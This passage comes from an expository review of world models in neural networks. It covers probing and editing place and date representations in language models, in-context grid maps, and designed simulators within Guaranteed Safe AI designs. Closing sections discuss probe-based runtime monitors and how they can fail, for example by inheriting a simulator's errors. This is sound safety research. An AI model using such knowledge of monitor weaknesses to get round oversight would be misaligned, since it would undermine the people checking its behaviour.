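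| 70 billion | 0.911 | 0.864 | 0.359 | 0.835 | 0.885 | 0.746 |

Larger models did better on every list. Nonlinear probes on the largest model improved R² by at most 0.015, so a weighted sum captures nearly everything these probes could find. The resulting map is recognisable but imprecise. Even with an R² of 0.911, typical errors are about 30 percent as large as the spread of the places themselves, and for New York City the figure is 80 percent.

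Accuracy rose through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. Asking the model for the location before giving the name made little difference, so the model seems to retrieve a place's location even when it isn't asked to. Putting ten random tokens before the name lowered accuracy, so the location read from the model, unlike an entry in an atlas, depends on what came before it.

Some of this structure can be detected even in commercial models whose activations outsiders cannot inspect. Many companies sell access to embedding models, which return a single vector for each text. In *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*, Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (2026) subtracted the vectors of a few early texts from those of a few late ones and ranked other texts along the resulting direction. They recovered a meaningful order in time and, with other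 examples, in space. The method needs no trained probe, but it only ranks texts and offers no way to edit the model. One test used presidents' yearly addresses to Congress, where the order could partly reflect changing topics.

### Did the model draw the map, or did the probe?

Gurnee and Tegmark raise an objection to their own result. Suppose the model represents only which country a place is in, with one direction d_c of length 1 for each country c, all perpendicular to one another. The probe's training data contain the true latitudes, so the probe could use the weights

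w = Σ (latitude of country c) × d_c

For any place in France, every term except the one for France is zero, so the probe returns France's latitude. The plotted results would look like a world map with each city at the centre of its country, but the geometry would come from the probe's labels. The model itself would represent only which country each place is in.

To test this, the researchers left a whole country out of the probe's training data and then used the probe to locate it. A probe that relied on separate country features would have no latitude for the missing country. They did the same with American states, New York boroughs, and centuries, decades or years. In a second test, they left out a type of entity, such as all natural landmarks, to check whether the same direction works for both cities and lakes.

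They scored the results by proximity error, which is, for each place, the share of all places whose predicted positions are closer to its true location than its own predicted position is. A perfect probe scores 0 and a random one scores 0.5. The table gives the scores for the largest model.

| List | Region or period included | Region or period left out | Type included | Type left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
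| World | 0.071 | 0.164 | 0.113 | 0.147 |
| United States | 0.121 | 0.188 | 0.173 | 0.203 |
| New York City | 0.262 | 0.433 | 0.266 | 0.322 |
| Historical figures | 0.115 | 0.119 | 0.149 | 0.149 |
| Songs, films, books | 0.105 | 0.122 | 0.159 | 0.271 |
| Headlines | 0.182 | 0.200 | 0.144 | 0.219 |

In the first test, a probe trained without examples from a given century dates people from that century almost as accurately as before. On the world map, the error more than doubles but stays far below chance, and when a New York borough is left out, the probe performs close to chance. Plots of the missing countries show that the probes usually put them in the right direction but not in the right place. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the model has its own spatial features and that the probe memorises how to convert them into latitude and longitude.

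These results count against the simplest version of the objection, in which the model has one independent feature per country, but they don't rule out features that cover overlapping regions. If the model has a feature for West Africa, a probe can learn the region's location from Nigeria and Senegal, then locate Ghana roughly without any examples from Ghana. Gurnee and Tegmark concede that a hierarchy of such features could explain their results.

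### Curves instead of straight lines

Instead of choosing a quantity such as latitude in advance, Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, lets the data determine which functions of a place or date the activations make readable. Let z be the release date of a song. Modell assumes that the activations are a sum, φ(z) plus everything else the model represents about the song. As z runs from 1950 to 2020, φ(z) traces a curve, called a manifold in the general case, and the curve can bend through several dimensions:

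φ(z) = f₁(z)u₁ + f₂(z)u₂ + …

Each f is a function of the date and each u is a direction in the activations. The method finds them in two steps:

1. Search for the function f and the weights w and b for which w · x + b comes closest to f(z), where x is the activation vector. A penalty keeps f smooth. Then search for the next function, which must be uncorrelated with those already found, and so on.
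2. For each function, find the direction u along which the activations change as f(z) changes.

In the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2, the most readable function of time was almost exactly the year. For places in the United States, the most readable function was easier to read than either latitude or longitude. Modell then recombined the functions so that each would be close to zero for most inputs. Each new time function picked out roughly one decade, with R² between 0.34 and 0.44, and many of the new space functions picked out a single state.

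The country objection was therefore partly right. The model's activations support both a rough map and a rough list of states, and a sufficiently curved surface can contain both. As with the rows and columns in Sudoku, being able to read a description from the activations doesn't show which one the model relies on.

### Early edits to places and dates

Gurnee and Tegmark also found single neurons that track location or date fairly well for every type of entity. The neurons' weights point in nearly the same direction as a probe's, although no one trained the neurons on coordinates. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the researchers held one date neuron at various values while the model completed "[title] by [creator] was written in 19". This changed the model's top prediction for the decade in three examples, a song, a film and a book.

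In a second experiment, the researchers set this neuron to zero while the model processed Wikipedia text, and listed the ten predictions that worsened most. Only two were digits of a year, while seven were parts of titles, such as the name of a band's third album. Information about the period may help the model predict titles, or the neuron may also take part in some unrelated computation.

In *More than Correlation*, Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023) made the first systematic edits to locations inside language models, using two smaller models, DeBERTa-v2 and GPT-Neo. They used gradient descent, as in the first Othello edits, to shift a city's activations until a probe read the location they wanted. They then checked the effect on the country in two ways.

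The first check used a classifier trained to name a city's country from the model's last layer. Moving the probed location closer to the city's true location made the classifier more accurate, moving it away made it less accurate, and random changes had no effect. Giving Tokyo the coordinates of Buenos Aires raised the scores for Argentina and Brazil and lowered those for Japan, China and South Korea, but not by enough to change the answer.

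The second check used GPT-Neo's own prediction after the words "is located in the country of". Making the location more exact raised accuracy by only 0.18 percentage points, while making it less exact reduced accuracy to nearly zero. Chen and colleagues think the model was already close to its best, so only the harmful edit could change accuracy much. But moving the activations eighty steps away from the right location may push them far outside their normal range and damage much more than the model's knowledge of geography. The researchers describe a control with random changes for the classifier but not for this test.

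In both checks, success meant a change in the country prediction or its score. Chen and colleagues left the effect on tasks unrelated to geography for future work.

### Moving an object described in the prompt

Models can also pick up locations from a sentence such as "The cup is above the table." In *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025) trained probes on the activations of a 3-billion-parameter Llama-3.2 model as it processed such sentences, which covered 61 objects and six spatial relations. Linear probes identified the relations almost perfectly.

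The directions also combined as they would in ordinary space, but only after the researchers projected them into a few dimensions. In that projection, the sum of the directions for "above" and "right" had a cosine similarity of 0.99 with the direction for "above and right", compared with 0.39 in the full activations.

The researchers then added one relation's direction to the final token's activations, asked the model where the object was, and counted the edit as a success if the answer contained the word for that relation.

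| Relation | Successful edits out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Above | 100 |
| Below | 100 |
| Left | 100 |
| Right | 79 |
| In front | 62 |
| Behind | 5 |

The overall rate was 74.3 percent. Tehenan and colleagues suggest that "in front of" is hard to steer because it consists of several words, but this can't explain the much worse result for "behind", which is a single word. The projection may be the cause, because it makes "in front" and "behind" almost exact opposites, although they are nearly perpendicular in the full activations.

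A larger weakness is that an edit could pass the test just by making the word "above" more likely, without moving anything in the model's representation of the scene. A better test would include questions about the edit's consequences. For example, if the cup is now below the table, the table should be above the cup, and a ball that rolls off the table could land in the cup. Tehenan and colleagues report no such questions and no check that other objects stayed where they were.

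### Steering along the timeline

Modell's edits are the most thorough of the group, although they cover only time. To steer a song towards the year z, Modell adds the matching point of the curve to the activations at the end of the title:

x′ = x + 100φ(z)

The experiment used 1,400 songs, films and books, 200 from each decade, and tested 70 target years at each of the model's 32 layers. The measure of success was the probability that the model completed the sentence with a year within two years of the target.

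The edits worked best at layer 8 or 14, depending on the work's real decade, and their success rate also depended heavily on the target year. They became much weaker after layer 15 and had no effect from layer 20 onwards. Probes can still read the date in the late layers even though edits there fail, as in the chess and Othello networks. The edits probably fail because the model has already copied the date to later tokens.

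Modell checked one side effect, whether the model still answered with a year. It usually did, except when the target was in the 1950s. The experiment doesn't show whether the model kept the right artist or changed its answers to other questions that depend on the date.

### What should a correct edit change?

The rules of Othello determine what else should change after an edit to the board, but no comparable rules exist for edits to places and dates. Suppose an analyst changes the release date of Queen's "Bohemian Rhapsody" from 1975 to 1995. The singer, Freddie Mercury, died in 1991. The model could now treat the song as a posthumous release, give Mercury a longer life, or keep everything else as it was, and each would be a reasonable reading of the edit.

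An Othello board changes with every move, but the location of Tokyo is a stored fact that the model retrieves when the name occurs, and nothing that happens in the text updates it. Reading that location accurately is therefore no evidence that the model has learned a transition rule. Gurnee and Tegmark similarly call their maps ingredients of a world model rather than a causal world model.

Researchers could still check part of the answer by testing whether a model's places and dates are consistent. If a model places Paris north of Lyon and Lyon north of Marseille, it should also place Paris north of Marseille, and it should date a musician's first album after the musician's birth. After an edit, such relations should hold for the new value and unrelated facts should stay the same, but none of these editing studies measured this.

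### A map that the model builds but does not use

Researchers can avoid the problem of the missing answer key by inventing a world in the prompt, because they know everything about it. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026), Lepori, Linzen and colleagues arranged unrelated words on a grid and gave language models only a list of the words visited on a random walk over it. The models had to infer from this list which words were neighbours. The open models were Gemma 3 with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters, and OLMo 2 with 13 billion.

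As the walk grew longer, the models' activations came to resemble the grid, with words a few steps apart also lying close together in the activations. When the models had to continue the walk, they reliably chose a neighbouring word. But when the walk was in the user's message and the model had to give the next word in its reply, they did worse, although their activations matched the grid just as well.

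A new task was harder still. After the walk, the models received about ten pairs of words that followed a hidden rule, such as "go two steps down", and had to apply the rule to another word. On a grid of 16 words they were right about 40 percent of the time, and in most other settings they did worse. For one-step rules on this grid, picking a random neighbour from the walk would be right 33 percent of the time.

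Some models scored above 75 percent when the prompt listed each word's coordinates, so the rule itself wasn't the main obstacle. Activations for words in the example pairs reflected the grid less well than those for the same words in the walk, which suggests that the models had built a map from the walk but didn't use it in the pairs, where they needed it.

Lepori and colleagues also tested four models that write out their reasoning before they answer: Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5. Some did fairly well when the words lay along a line, but accuracy fell sharply on grids. When the prompt included the coordinates, both Gemini models were almost always right. Newer models have replaced all four, so these scores don't describe the best systems of late 2026.

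### Examples that bring the map into use

Seven months later, *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues, 2026) showed that putting up to 32 solved examples before the question could fix much of this. Each example had its own walk, pairs and answer, and the words, here names of fruit, had new positions every time. A model could therefore learn from the examples what to do with a walk, but could not copy an answer from them. Accuracy rose in all nine models tested, which came from seven families, and examples from grids of a different shape also helped.

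Their probes show what changed inside three Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. For each pair of fruits u and v, a linear map turns the activations into points z_u and z_v in two dimensions (four for one of the five grids), and the probe estimates the probability that the fruits are neighbours as

p = σ(β − ‖z_u − z_v‖²)

where σ turns any number into a probability and β is a cut-off learned in training. The probes did equally well with and without solved examples, so the examples didn't improve the map.

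The researchers then erased the map with the repeated-probing method of Elazar and colleagues. As a control, they removed an equal number of random directions of the same size. Erasing the map lowered the probability of the right answer more than the control did, and this difference was larger when the prompt contained solved examples. The models therefore relied on the map more when given examples, though Matsutani and colleagues say other strategies, such as ruling out unlikely answers, also contributed to the gains.

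The model stored the map along different directions when the prompt included solved examples, and probes trained on those prompts couldn't read the map in prompts without examples.

### Agents that take the worse action

The map stays fixed in both grid studies. In *Represented but Not Used*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026) instead studied models whose actions change the situation at each step. They used the 7- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5 and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B. In one task, the model has 24 steps to reach a goal on a 5×5 grid with hidden obstacles, and it learns only about the four cells next to it. In the other, WebShop, it searches a simulated online shop for a product that matches a description.

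The researchers trained linear probes to read the value of each possible action. On the grid, an action's value is the length of the shortest remaining path, counting unexplored cells as free. In the shop, the value of clicking a product is the average reward over 40 trial continuations after the click. The table compares the best action according to the probe with the model's preferred action, as shares of all tested situations.

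| Task and model | Both right | Only the probe right | Only the model's action right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, Qwen2.5 7B | 39.6% | 58.3% | 1.8% | 0.3% |
| Grid, GPT-OSS-20B | 62.2% | 37.5% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Grid, Qwen2.5 32B | 64.0% | 34.2% | 0.2% | 1.6% |
| WebShop, Qwen2.5 7B | 40.4% | 43.9% | 8.3% | 7.4% |
| WebShop, GPT-OSS-20B | 42.5% | 39.8% | 12.7% | 5.0% |
| WebShop, Qwen2.5 32B | 40.4% | 39.8% | 9.5% | 10.3% |

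When the model made a wrong move on the grid, a probe could nearly always read the better move from the model's activations. The probe also ranked moves correctly when the best one led around an obstacle and the straight-line distance was misleading. That is hard to do with a weighted sum of simple facts about the map, which is some evidence that the probe didn't compute the moves' values itself.

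Luo and colleagues then tried to change the models' preferences by editing these values. Moving the activations along the probe's direction had little or inconsistent effect, so they tried a direction learned by predicting activations from values instead. For pairs of situations or products with different values, they measured the difference in value, Δv, and the difference in activations, Δh, and fitted B so that BΔv best predicted Δh. Adding Bδv to the activations, where δv is the desired change in value, shifted the models' preferences more consistently, mostly in late layers.

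A small example shows why the two directions can differ. Suppose one activation equals v + n and another equals n, where v is the value of an action and n is an unrelated fact. Subtracting the second activation from the first gives v, so the probe's direction is (1, −1). But when v rises by 1 and n stays the same, the activations change by (1, 0). An edit along the probe's direction would also lower the second activation, and so change n. Modell's second step, the averages that moved the taxi in the Manhattan network, and B all estimate how activations change with a fact.

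Finally, the researchers used the probe to choose the better action at each step and the learned edit to push the model towards it. On 100 new grids, the success rate rose from 14 to 30 percent for the smaller Qwen model, from 58 to 64 percent for GPT-OSS-20B and from 59 to 68 percent for the larger Qwen model. The edit may not account for all of this improvement, because the controller also replaced moves into known obstacles with the best valid move. In the shop, average rewards rose for all three models, and the larger Qwen model had the largest gain, from 0.358 to 0.452.

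Unlike most editing studies, this one checked for an unwanted side effect by measuring the share of invalid actions. In the shop, that share rose from 0 to 1.0 percent for the smaller Qwen model and from 0.1 to 0.4 percent for GPT-OSS-20B, but fell from 9.7 to 6.2 percent for the larger Qwen model. On the grid, it never exceeded 0.2 percent.

### A deadline that doesn't affect the choice

Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, found a similar gap for time. They studied how a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model chooses between a smaller reward soon and a larger one later. The model's activations for time spans in the prompt form clusters ordered from seconds to centuries. Probes read the model's preference best at layer 26, with 99.2 percent accuracy, but edits worked best at layers 19 to 22. An edit at layer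 22 multiplied the odds of a long-term answer by about 3.4, but somewhat stronger edits made the model's text worse.

The researchers also tested whether the model's choices fit the dates in the prompt. The model could choose $20,000 in six months or a much larger sum in ten years, and the prompt set a deadline between one and five years away, so only the $20,000 could pay out in time. The model chose the larger sum 47 to 53 percent of the time, apparently because it chose based on the order of the options. Changing the size of that sum had almost no effect.

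In a comparison of 30 models, only leading commercial models, including the Claude family, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4, chose the option that met the deadline at least 95 percent of the time. The smaller Claude models did this with a simple two-way rule that failed for longer deadlines. Researchers outside the companies can't probe or edit these commercial models, so the evidence about internal maps and timelines comes from weaker models.

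## What does a designed simulator offer that a probed network does not?

The studies so far tried to recover a world model from a network that had learned it. Engineers can instead write down the state and the rules first and make the AI system plan with them.

A delivery robot works in a town with two bridges. From its depot, the hospital is 2 kilometres away over Mill Bridge and 5 kilometres away over Station Bridge. If the robot receives the message "Mill Bridge is closed", it should take Station Bridge to the hospital, while its deliveries on the depot's side of the river should stay the same.

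Suppose the robot plans with a map program that stores a list of junctions and a list of streets with their lengths. An engineer closes Mill Bridge by deleting its entry, and a standard search finds the shortest route over the remaining streets. To check the change, the engineer can compute the routes between all pairs of addresses before and after it. Only the routes that used Mill Bridge should differ. With 1,000 addresses there are 999,000 routes, few enough for a computer to check them all.

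The remaining errors come from outside the route search. For example, "closed" may mean closed to cars but open to robots, or Station Bridge may have steps that the list of streets doesn't record.

### A guarantee relative to the world model

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose to build AI safety around explicit models of this kind. Their design has three parts:

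- a world model, which describes how the AI system's outputs affect the world;
- a safety specification, which states mathematically which effects are acceptable;
- a verifier, which produces evidence that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The evidence may be a proof or an upper limit on the probability of failure.

For the robot, the specification could be "never drive onto a closed bridge", and the verifier could check every proposed route against the map before the robot moves. The route can come from a network that nobody understands, because the verifier checks only the route. The verifier needs a world model, in this case the map, because people care about outcomes. Without the map, it could forbid a specific output, such as a left turn at one junction, but it couldn't determine which turns lead onto the bridge.

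The guarantee is therefore only as good as the map. Suppose the verifier proves that a plan meets the specification for n steps, and the world model is wrong with probability at most ε per step. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that the plan should then meet the specification in the real world with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

If ε is 0.1 percent, this is 90.5 percent for 100 steps and 36.8 percent for 1,000. The proof is valid in both cases, but someone still has to estimate ε.

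Dalrymple and colleagues grade world models from 0 to 5 by how much safety they would provide. A trained black-box simulator gets level 1, causal models that human experts have fully audited get level 3, and models proved to be faithful simplifications of the laws of physics get level 4.

Dalrymple and colleagues prefer an explicit world model mainly because it may be much simpler than the policy that acts in it. The rules of chess fit on a page, but nobody can write down a strong player's policy so briefly. An explicit model also exposes its assumptions, so regulators and the public can challenge them. They mention another route to a guarantee, extracting a readable policy from a network and proving it safe. They expect this to be harder in many cases, but call it an empirical question.

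Reading only the world model out of a network would avoid having to understand the whole policy. But the chess comparison is about rules as people write them. If a network stores those rules as hundreds of partial, inexact ones, as Othello-GPT seems to do at least in part, much of this advantage disappears.

Dalrymple and colleagues give three replies to the objection that the world is too complex to model adequately. The first is that a world model can include its own uncertainty, and the second is that every approach to safety relies on some assumptions about the world. The third is that an AI system able to carry out dangerous plans reliably must be able to predict the world well, so accurate models must be possible. The third reply shows that an accurate model could exist, but not that people could read it.

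People are especially hard to model, so the proposal suggests listing a set of possible behaviours and requiring the verifier to check the plan against each one. This keeps the model readable, but a robot that has to allow for every step a pedestrian might take could often be unable to find a route it can prove safe.

Because any world model can be wrong, Dalrymple and colleagues also want monitors that check the model's assumptions while the system runs, and a backup controller that can bring the system to a safe state. The backup controller is needed because switching the system off isn't always safe, for example when a robot is halfway across a bridge.

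### Simulators that language models write

The main disadvantage of designed simulators has always been that people have to build one for each new domain. Language models can now do much of this work by writing the simulator as a program, often called a code world model. According to *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026), an early system called WorldCoder builds a Python model of its environment from experience and revises it when new observations contradict it. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) describes the general approach as moving the world model out of the network into an artifact that people can inspect, replay and verify.

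Schwoebel, Semenec and colleagues (2026), in *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models*, build such programs as follows:

1. A person lists the variables, the possible actions and the rules in plain language, along with invariants, which are conditions that must hold in every state. For the robot, an invariant could be that it is always in exactly one place.
2. A language model writes a function that takes a state and an action and returns the next state.
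3. The system runs the function on test cases and rejects it if it crashes or breaks an invariant. A second language model can also compare it with the rules.

Schwoebel and colleagues write that coherence in such a program is "a property you check, not one you infer". The taxi study had to estimate coherence by comparing thousands of continuations, whereas an engineer can confirm in the program's code that the function depends only on the current state and the action. Two histories that lead to the same state must then have the same continuations, however long. The program may still have the wrong rules, but it will apply them consistently.

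Schwoebel and colleagues compared two uses of a small language model with 7 billion parameters. Given a simulated world's rules, the model either wrote a program from them or predicted each new state directly. The three test worlds were simple simulations of a software project, a shared orchard and a hospital queue.

| Test | Program | Direct prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 20-step sequences with every state exactly right, all three worlds | 24 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
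| Correct next state when the numbers are ten times larger, software project | 100% | 40% |
| Steps per second, software project | 14,997 | 0.32 |

Direct prediction fails because errors accumulate. Even a much better model, with 99 percent accuracy at each step, would complete only 82 percent of 20-step sequences without an error. When the language model writes a program instead, it makes its mistakes while writing, and people can look for them before anyone uses the program.

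Cost is a weaker objection to designed simulators than it once was. In *When a Verified World Model Still Loses*, Aguilar Martín (2026) reports spending about two dollars on language models for an entire study of game simulators. However, *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) warns that repeatedly writing, correcting and running such programs can take a lot of computation.

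### Errors in the specification and in perception

The programs were exact because people had supplied the rules. When Schwoebel and colleagues instead gave the language model 1,000 observed transitions of the software project, its program was right on only 43 percent of test cases. Larger models from two other families did no better. One rule had a visible effect only after the project had built up a lot of debt. Random actions rarely led to that much debt, so the data didn't determine the rule.

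A program can pass the automatic checks and still have wrong rules. When a weaker model with 3 billion parameters wrote the programs, all of them passed, but none handled every case correctly. "Verified" in this method means that a program respects the declared invariants and passes the tests. People would also need to check the program's rules for it to count as a designed simulator.

Aguilar Martín shows how much a single missing rule can matter, using a small chess-like game on a 5×5 board. If neither general has fallen after 100 moves, the player with more pieces wins. This rule decides only 2.5 percent of games between random players, but about half of those between competent programs. The chance that N random test games all miss a rule that decides a share r of games is

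(1 − r)ᴺ

With r = 0.0253 and N = 40, this is about 36 percent.

Aguilar Martín had a language model write 20 programs from rules that left out this ending. Nine passed the test on random games, all because the ending had not come up in their samples. A search program that planned with these nine scored 34.5 percent against an opponent that planned with the true rules, counting draws as half a win. Evenly matched players would each score about 50 percent. When the ending came up in the examples, the language model didn't work out the missing rule, so those programs failed the test. All 20 programs written from the complete rules passed.

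The same could happen with a rule about the bridge. Suppose Mill Bridge closes to small vehicles in high wind, which affects one trip in a thousand. A program that omits this rule has a 37 percent chance of matching every record in a log of 1,000 random trips.

If a world is small enough, engineers can remove this doubt by checking all of it. Aguilar Martín compared a tic-tac-toe program with the true game on all 5,478 reachable positions and 16,167 moves and found no error that could affect play. This gives the program a known range of validity, the fifth of the five jobs for a substitute. Larger games have too many positions to check, so testers have to concentrate on those a good player would reach.

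Perception can also go wrong even when the transition rule is perfect. In a version of tic-tac-toe that hides part of the board from the players, one program got the result of every move right but correctly computed what a player would see only 2 percent of the time. No test of the transition rule could have caught this, because the rule doesn't cover what a player sees. Similarly, the map program may handle a closed bridge perfectly while the robot mistakes one bridge for the other.

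### A simulator that the policy ignores

A correct simulator helps only if the rest of the system uses it. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) let nine vision-language models try out actions in an exact copy of their environment before acting. The tasks included pushing boxes in a puzzle game, finding a way through a house and controlling a robot arm.

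GPT-5 used the copy in only 21 percent of the tasks, and its success rate rose only from 47 to 48 percent. Llama 4 Maverick used it in nearly all of them, but its success rate fell from 35 to 27 percent. With access to the copy, six models did worse, one did the same and two did slightly better. Success fell further when the models had to simulate every action before taking it. Qian and colleagues found that the models often misread the results or kept replanning without making progress. These models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may do better.

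A policy trained on simulated experience may also not consult the simulator after training, as *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out. If the robot's policy works this way, an engineer could delete Mill Bridge from the map and the robot would still drive towards it until someone retrained the policy.

Designers can prevent this. A classical search program has to run the simulator to choose a move. In Dalrymple and colleagues' design, the verifier has to approve every output, so a policy that ignores the map can propose a route over the closed bridge but can't carry it out.

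### A separate simulator can be just as hard to read

Suppose the engineers replace the map program with a learned simulator, a network trained on a year of recordings from the robot's camera. It predicts the next images for any driving command. The simulator is an explicit world-model module because the robot plans by trying out commands in it, but it has no list of streets from which anyone could delete the bridge.

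The engineers could record the closed bridge and retrain the network. They could then test it by starting from an image of the bridge, giving the command to drive on and checking whether the predicted robot stops at the barrier. But they can test only a sample of situations, so they might miss errors. For example, the barrier might vanish from the predicted images after a few seconds, or the network might predict an open bridge at night even though it predicts the closure correctly by day.

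Planning makes such errors more dangerous. As Wang and colleagues explain, a planner can favour actions whose results the model predicts too optimistically. If the simulator wrongly predicts a gap in the barrier, the planner may choose a route through it because that is the shortest way to the hospital. Delgrange (2026), in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, gives a similar example, in which a warehouse robot discovers a shortcut it has rarely used. Its world model predicts that the route is safe because it has no data on the forklifts there. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* warns that the most important events, such as rare faults, may never appear in the training data.

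Delgrange proposes having a verifier mark such a route as uncertified. When a corridor is blocked, a language model would revise the specification, write a new program for the changed warehouse and submit it for checking. This is a research agenda rather than a working system, but the robot would once again use a world model that people can read.

Engineers who keep the learned simulator have to probe it like any other network. *What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (Xinyu Zhang, 2026) probes two simulators that learned the Atari games Breakout and Pong from images. IRIS turns each image into 16 tokens and predicts the next tokens with a transformer. DIAMOND starts from noise and gradually turns it into the next image. In Breakout, the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. The table gives the best R² of linear probes for Breakout, where a negative value means the probe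 did worse than always guessing the average.

| Fact | Probe on raw pixels | Probe on IRIS | Probe on DIAMOND |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, horizontal position | −1.31 | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Ball, vertical position | −0.48 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| Paddle position | 0.999 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| Score | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

A linear probe can read the paddle and the score from the pixels, so the results for those two are little evidence of what the simulators learned. The ball is a better test, and the probes on both simulators read it far more accurately than the probes on the pixels. In Pong, which has a simpler picture, they reached an R² of at least 0.95. But an R² of 0.58 means the typical error is about 65 percent of the spread of the ball's heights, which is too imprecise to tell whether the paddle will catch the ball.

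The edits are weaker evidence than those in Othello. Zhang pushed the activations in one layer of IRIS along the probes' directions and found that larger pushes changed the predictions more, with correlations of at least 0.96. But a large enough push in almost any direction would probably change the predictions too, and the experiment did not measure whether the ball appeared in the intended place.

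Zhang could read the learned simulators only because a designed one already existed. The labels for the probes came from the memory of the Atari console, where the game's program stores the ball's coordinates.

### The closed bridge in a probed network

Now suppose the robot has no separate simulator. A single network receives the message, the destination and the camera images, and chooses each turn. An analyst wants to know whether the network has accounted for the closure.

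The analyst can first train a probe to read "Mill Bridge is closed" from the activations, using past trips and the town's records of closures. But if nearly all past closures were of Mill Bridge, the probe could learn to respond only to the word "closed" and would then give the same answer for a message about Station Bridge.

Like the language models that ignored a deadline in their prompt, the network may not use the information that a good probe reads from its activations. The analyst can test this by leaving out the message, adding the "closed" direction to the activations and checking whether the robot switches to Station Bridge.

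The analyst must then check that the edit changes nothing else. For the map program, this meant comparing 999,000 routes. The network's choices may also depend on the camera images, the wording of the message and the trip so far, so nobody can list every case to check. The edit may work on a thousand test trips and still send the robot the wrong way in the rain. The analyst may also have to repeat the edit at every turn, because the network recomputes its activations each time.

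If no bridge ever closed during training, the network may have no direction that represents "closed", just as the orbit network's training gave it little need to represent a planet's mass. Recovering most of the streets from the taxi network wouldn't solve this, because the successful edits moved the taxi and left the streets unchanged.

An engineer could instead block the turn onto Mill Bridge after the network has chosen it. This is safe and simple, but the block is itself a small piece of designed simulator. The network would also still plan as if the bridge were open, so the robot might drive to the blocked turn and then have to find another way, which the taxi networks trained on shortest paths did badly.

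### Training a network to predict the state

Part of the difficulty is that these networks learned only to choose actions. Engineers can also train a network to predict the state. In *Better World Models Can Lead to Better Post-Training Performance*, Gupta, Leslie and colleagues (2025) tested this on Rubik's cubes with two or three squares along each edge. Their transformers received a scrambled cube and learned to write out a shortest solution. The input didn't include the cube's state after each move, so the networks had to keep track of it.

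In one version, the network first learned to predict the colour of every square after each random move in a series, then learned to solve cubes. In another, it learned both tasks together. Some networks then had a round of reinforcement learning, in which they tried several solutions and received a reward for those that worked. The table gives the share of larger cubes that the networks solved within three moves of the shortest solution.

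| Training | Solutions only from half the data | Solutions from all the data | Half the data, then reinforcement learning on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves only | 14.7% | 15.0% | 16.9% |
| Colours first, then moves | 23.5% | 24.2% | 27.9% |
| Colours and moves together | 25.7% | 26.8% | 29.6% |

The networks in the last two rows of this table also learned to predict colours, even where the column heading mentions only solutions. Learning both tasks together used the same cubes and solutions as learning the moves alone, so the gain in the bottom row comes from the colour labels, not from extra puzzles.

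State prediction also made the networks easier to read and edit. Gupta and colleagues used probe directions to replace the whole cube in the activations with one that needed different moves. The networks trained to predict colours more often chose a good move for the new cube. They needed only a little of this training. When both kinds of training shared a fixed amount of data, the longest runs did best when about an eighth of it went to colours.

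Joint training was much less successful in chess, where it made the board easier to read but hardly made the networks sounder. But Gupta and colleagues measured average success on test cubes, while Balogh and Jelasity searched for games in which the network would fail. State prediction may well improve typical performance without removing the rare errors that an opponent can exploit.

This method could fill the gap in the robot's training data. The map program could generate millions of practice trips with different bridges closed, and the network could learn to predict which bridges are open as well as where to turn. But mistakes in the map program would pass into the network. Schwoebel and colleagues measured such an effect by training a language model on 256 simulated medical specialties with some of the diagnoses deliberately wrong. Its accuracy on new specialties fell from 35 percent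 when all the training diagnoses were right to 19 percent when all were wrong.

The method also depends on having a simulator. Gupta and colleagues needed a program that computes exactly how each turn moves the squares in order to produce the labels. To score the edits, they needed a table of all 3.67 million states of the small cube and a program that solves the large one.

### Using probes as monitors

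A probed network and a designed simulator can also run side by side. While the network drives the robot, the map program keeps its own record of the robot's position and of which bridges are open. Probes read the same facts from the network's activations, and an alarm goes off if the two disagree. If the activations still represent Mill Bridge as open after it has closed, the alarm could go off while the robot is still at the depot, before it does anything wrong.

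The alarm doesn't show whether the network or the map is wrong. The network may have missed the message, or its camera may have picked up a barrier that isn't on the map yet. Both are worth knowing. The second is the kind of evidence against the world model that Dalrymple and colleagues want their monitors to detect.

Engineers have to know how often the probe is wrong before they rely on the alarm. Suppose it misreads the position on 1 percent of steps. If these errors are independent, a trip of 200 steps has an 87 percent chance of at least one false alarm. Requiring three disagreements in a row would cut that chance to about 0.02 percent. But real errors tend to cluster, for example on long trips, so the engineers would have to measure the clustering. They can do this only if they know the true state at each step, which the map program supplies.

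The simulator therefore provides both the labels for the probe and the standard for judging the probe's errors. If the map swaps the names of the two bridges, a probe trained on it will learn the same mistake, and the monitor will show perfect agreement. Wang and colleagues argue more generally that an evaluator is useful only if it is sufficiently independent of the system it evaluates.

Calibrating the probe where engineers have a map and then using it where they don't works only if the probe behaves the same way in both places. The Sudoku probes lost their accuracy merely because the grids were fuller than those in their training data, although the network was still solving the same puzzles. In an unmapped district, the engineers would have no record to check the probe against, so they couldn't detect such a loss.

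Measurements can replace the simulator for some of this work. A satellite receiver can confirm the robot's position, and a person can inspect the bridge. Each check gives the true state at one place and time, so enough of them could calibrate a probe that reads the present state. They are much less useful for checking predictions about actions that nobody has tried. To check what the network predicts would happen if the robot drove onto a damaged bridge, the engineers need either a simulator they trust or a robot they are willing to risk.
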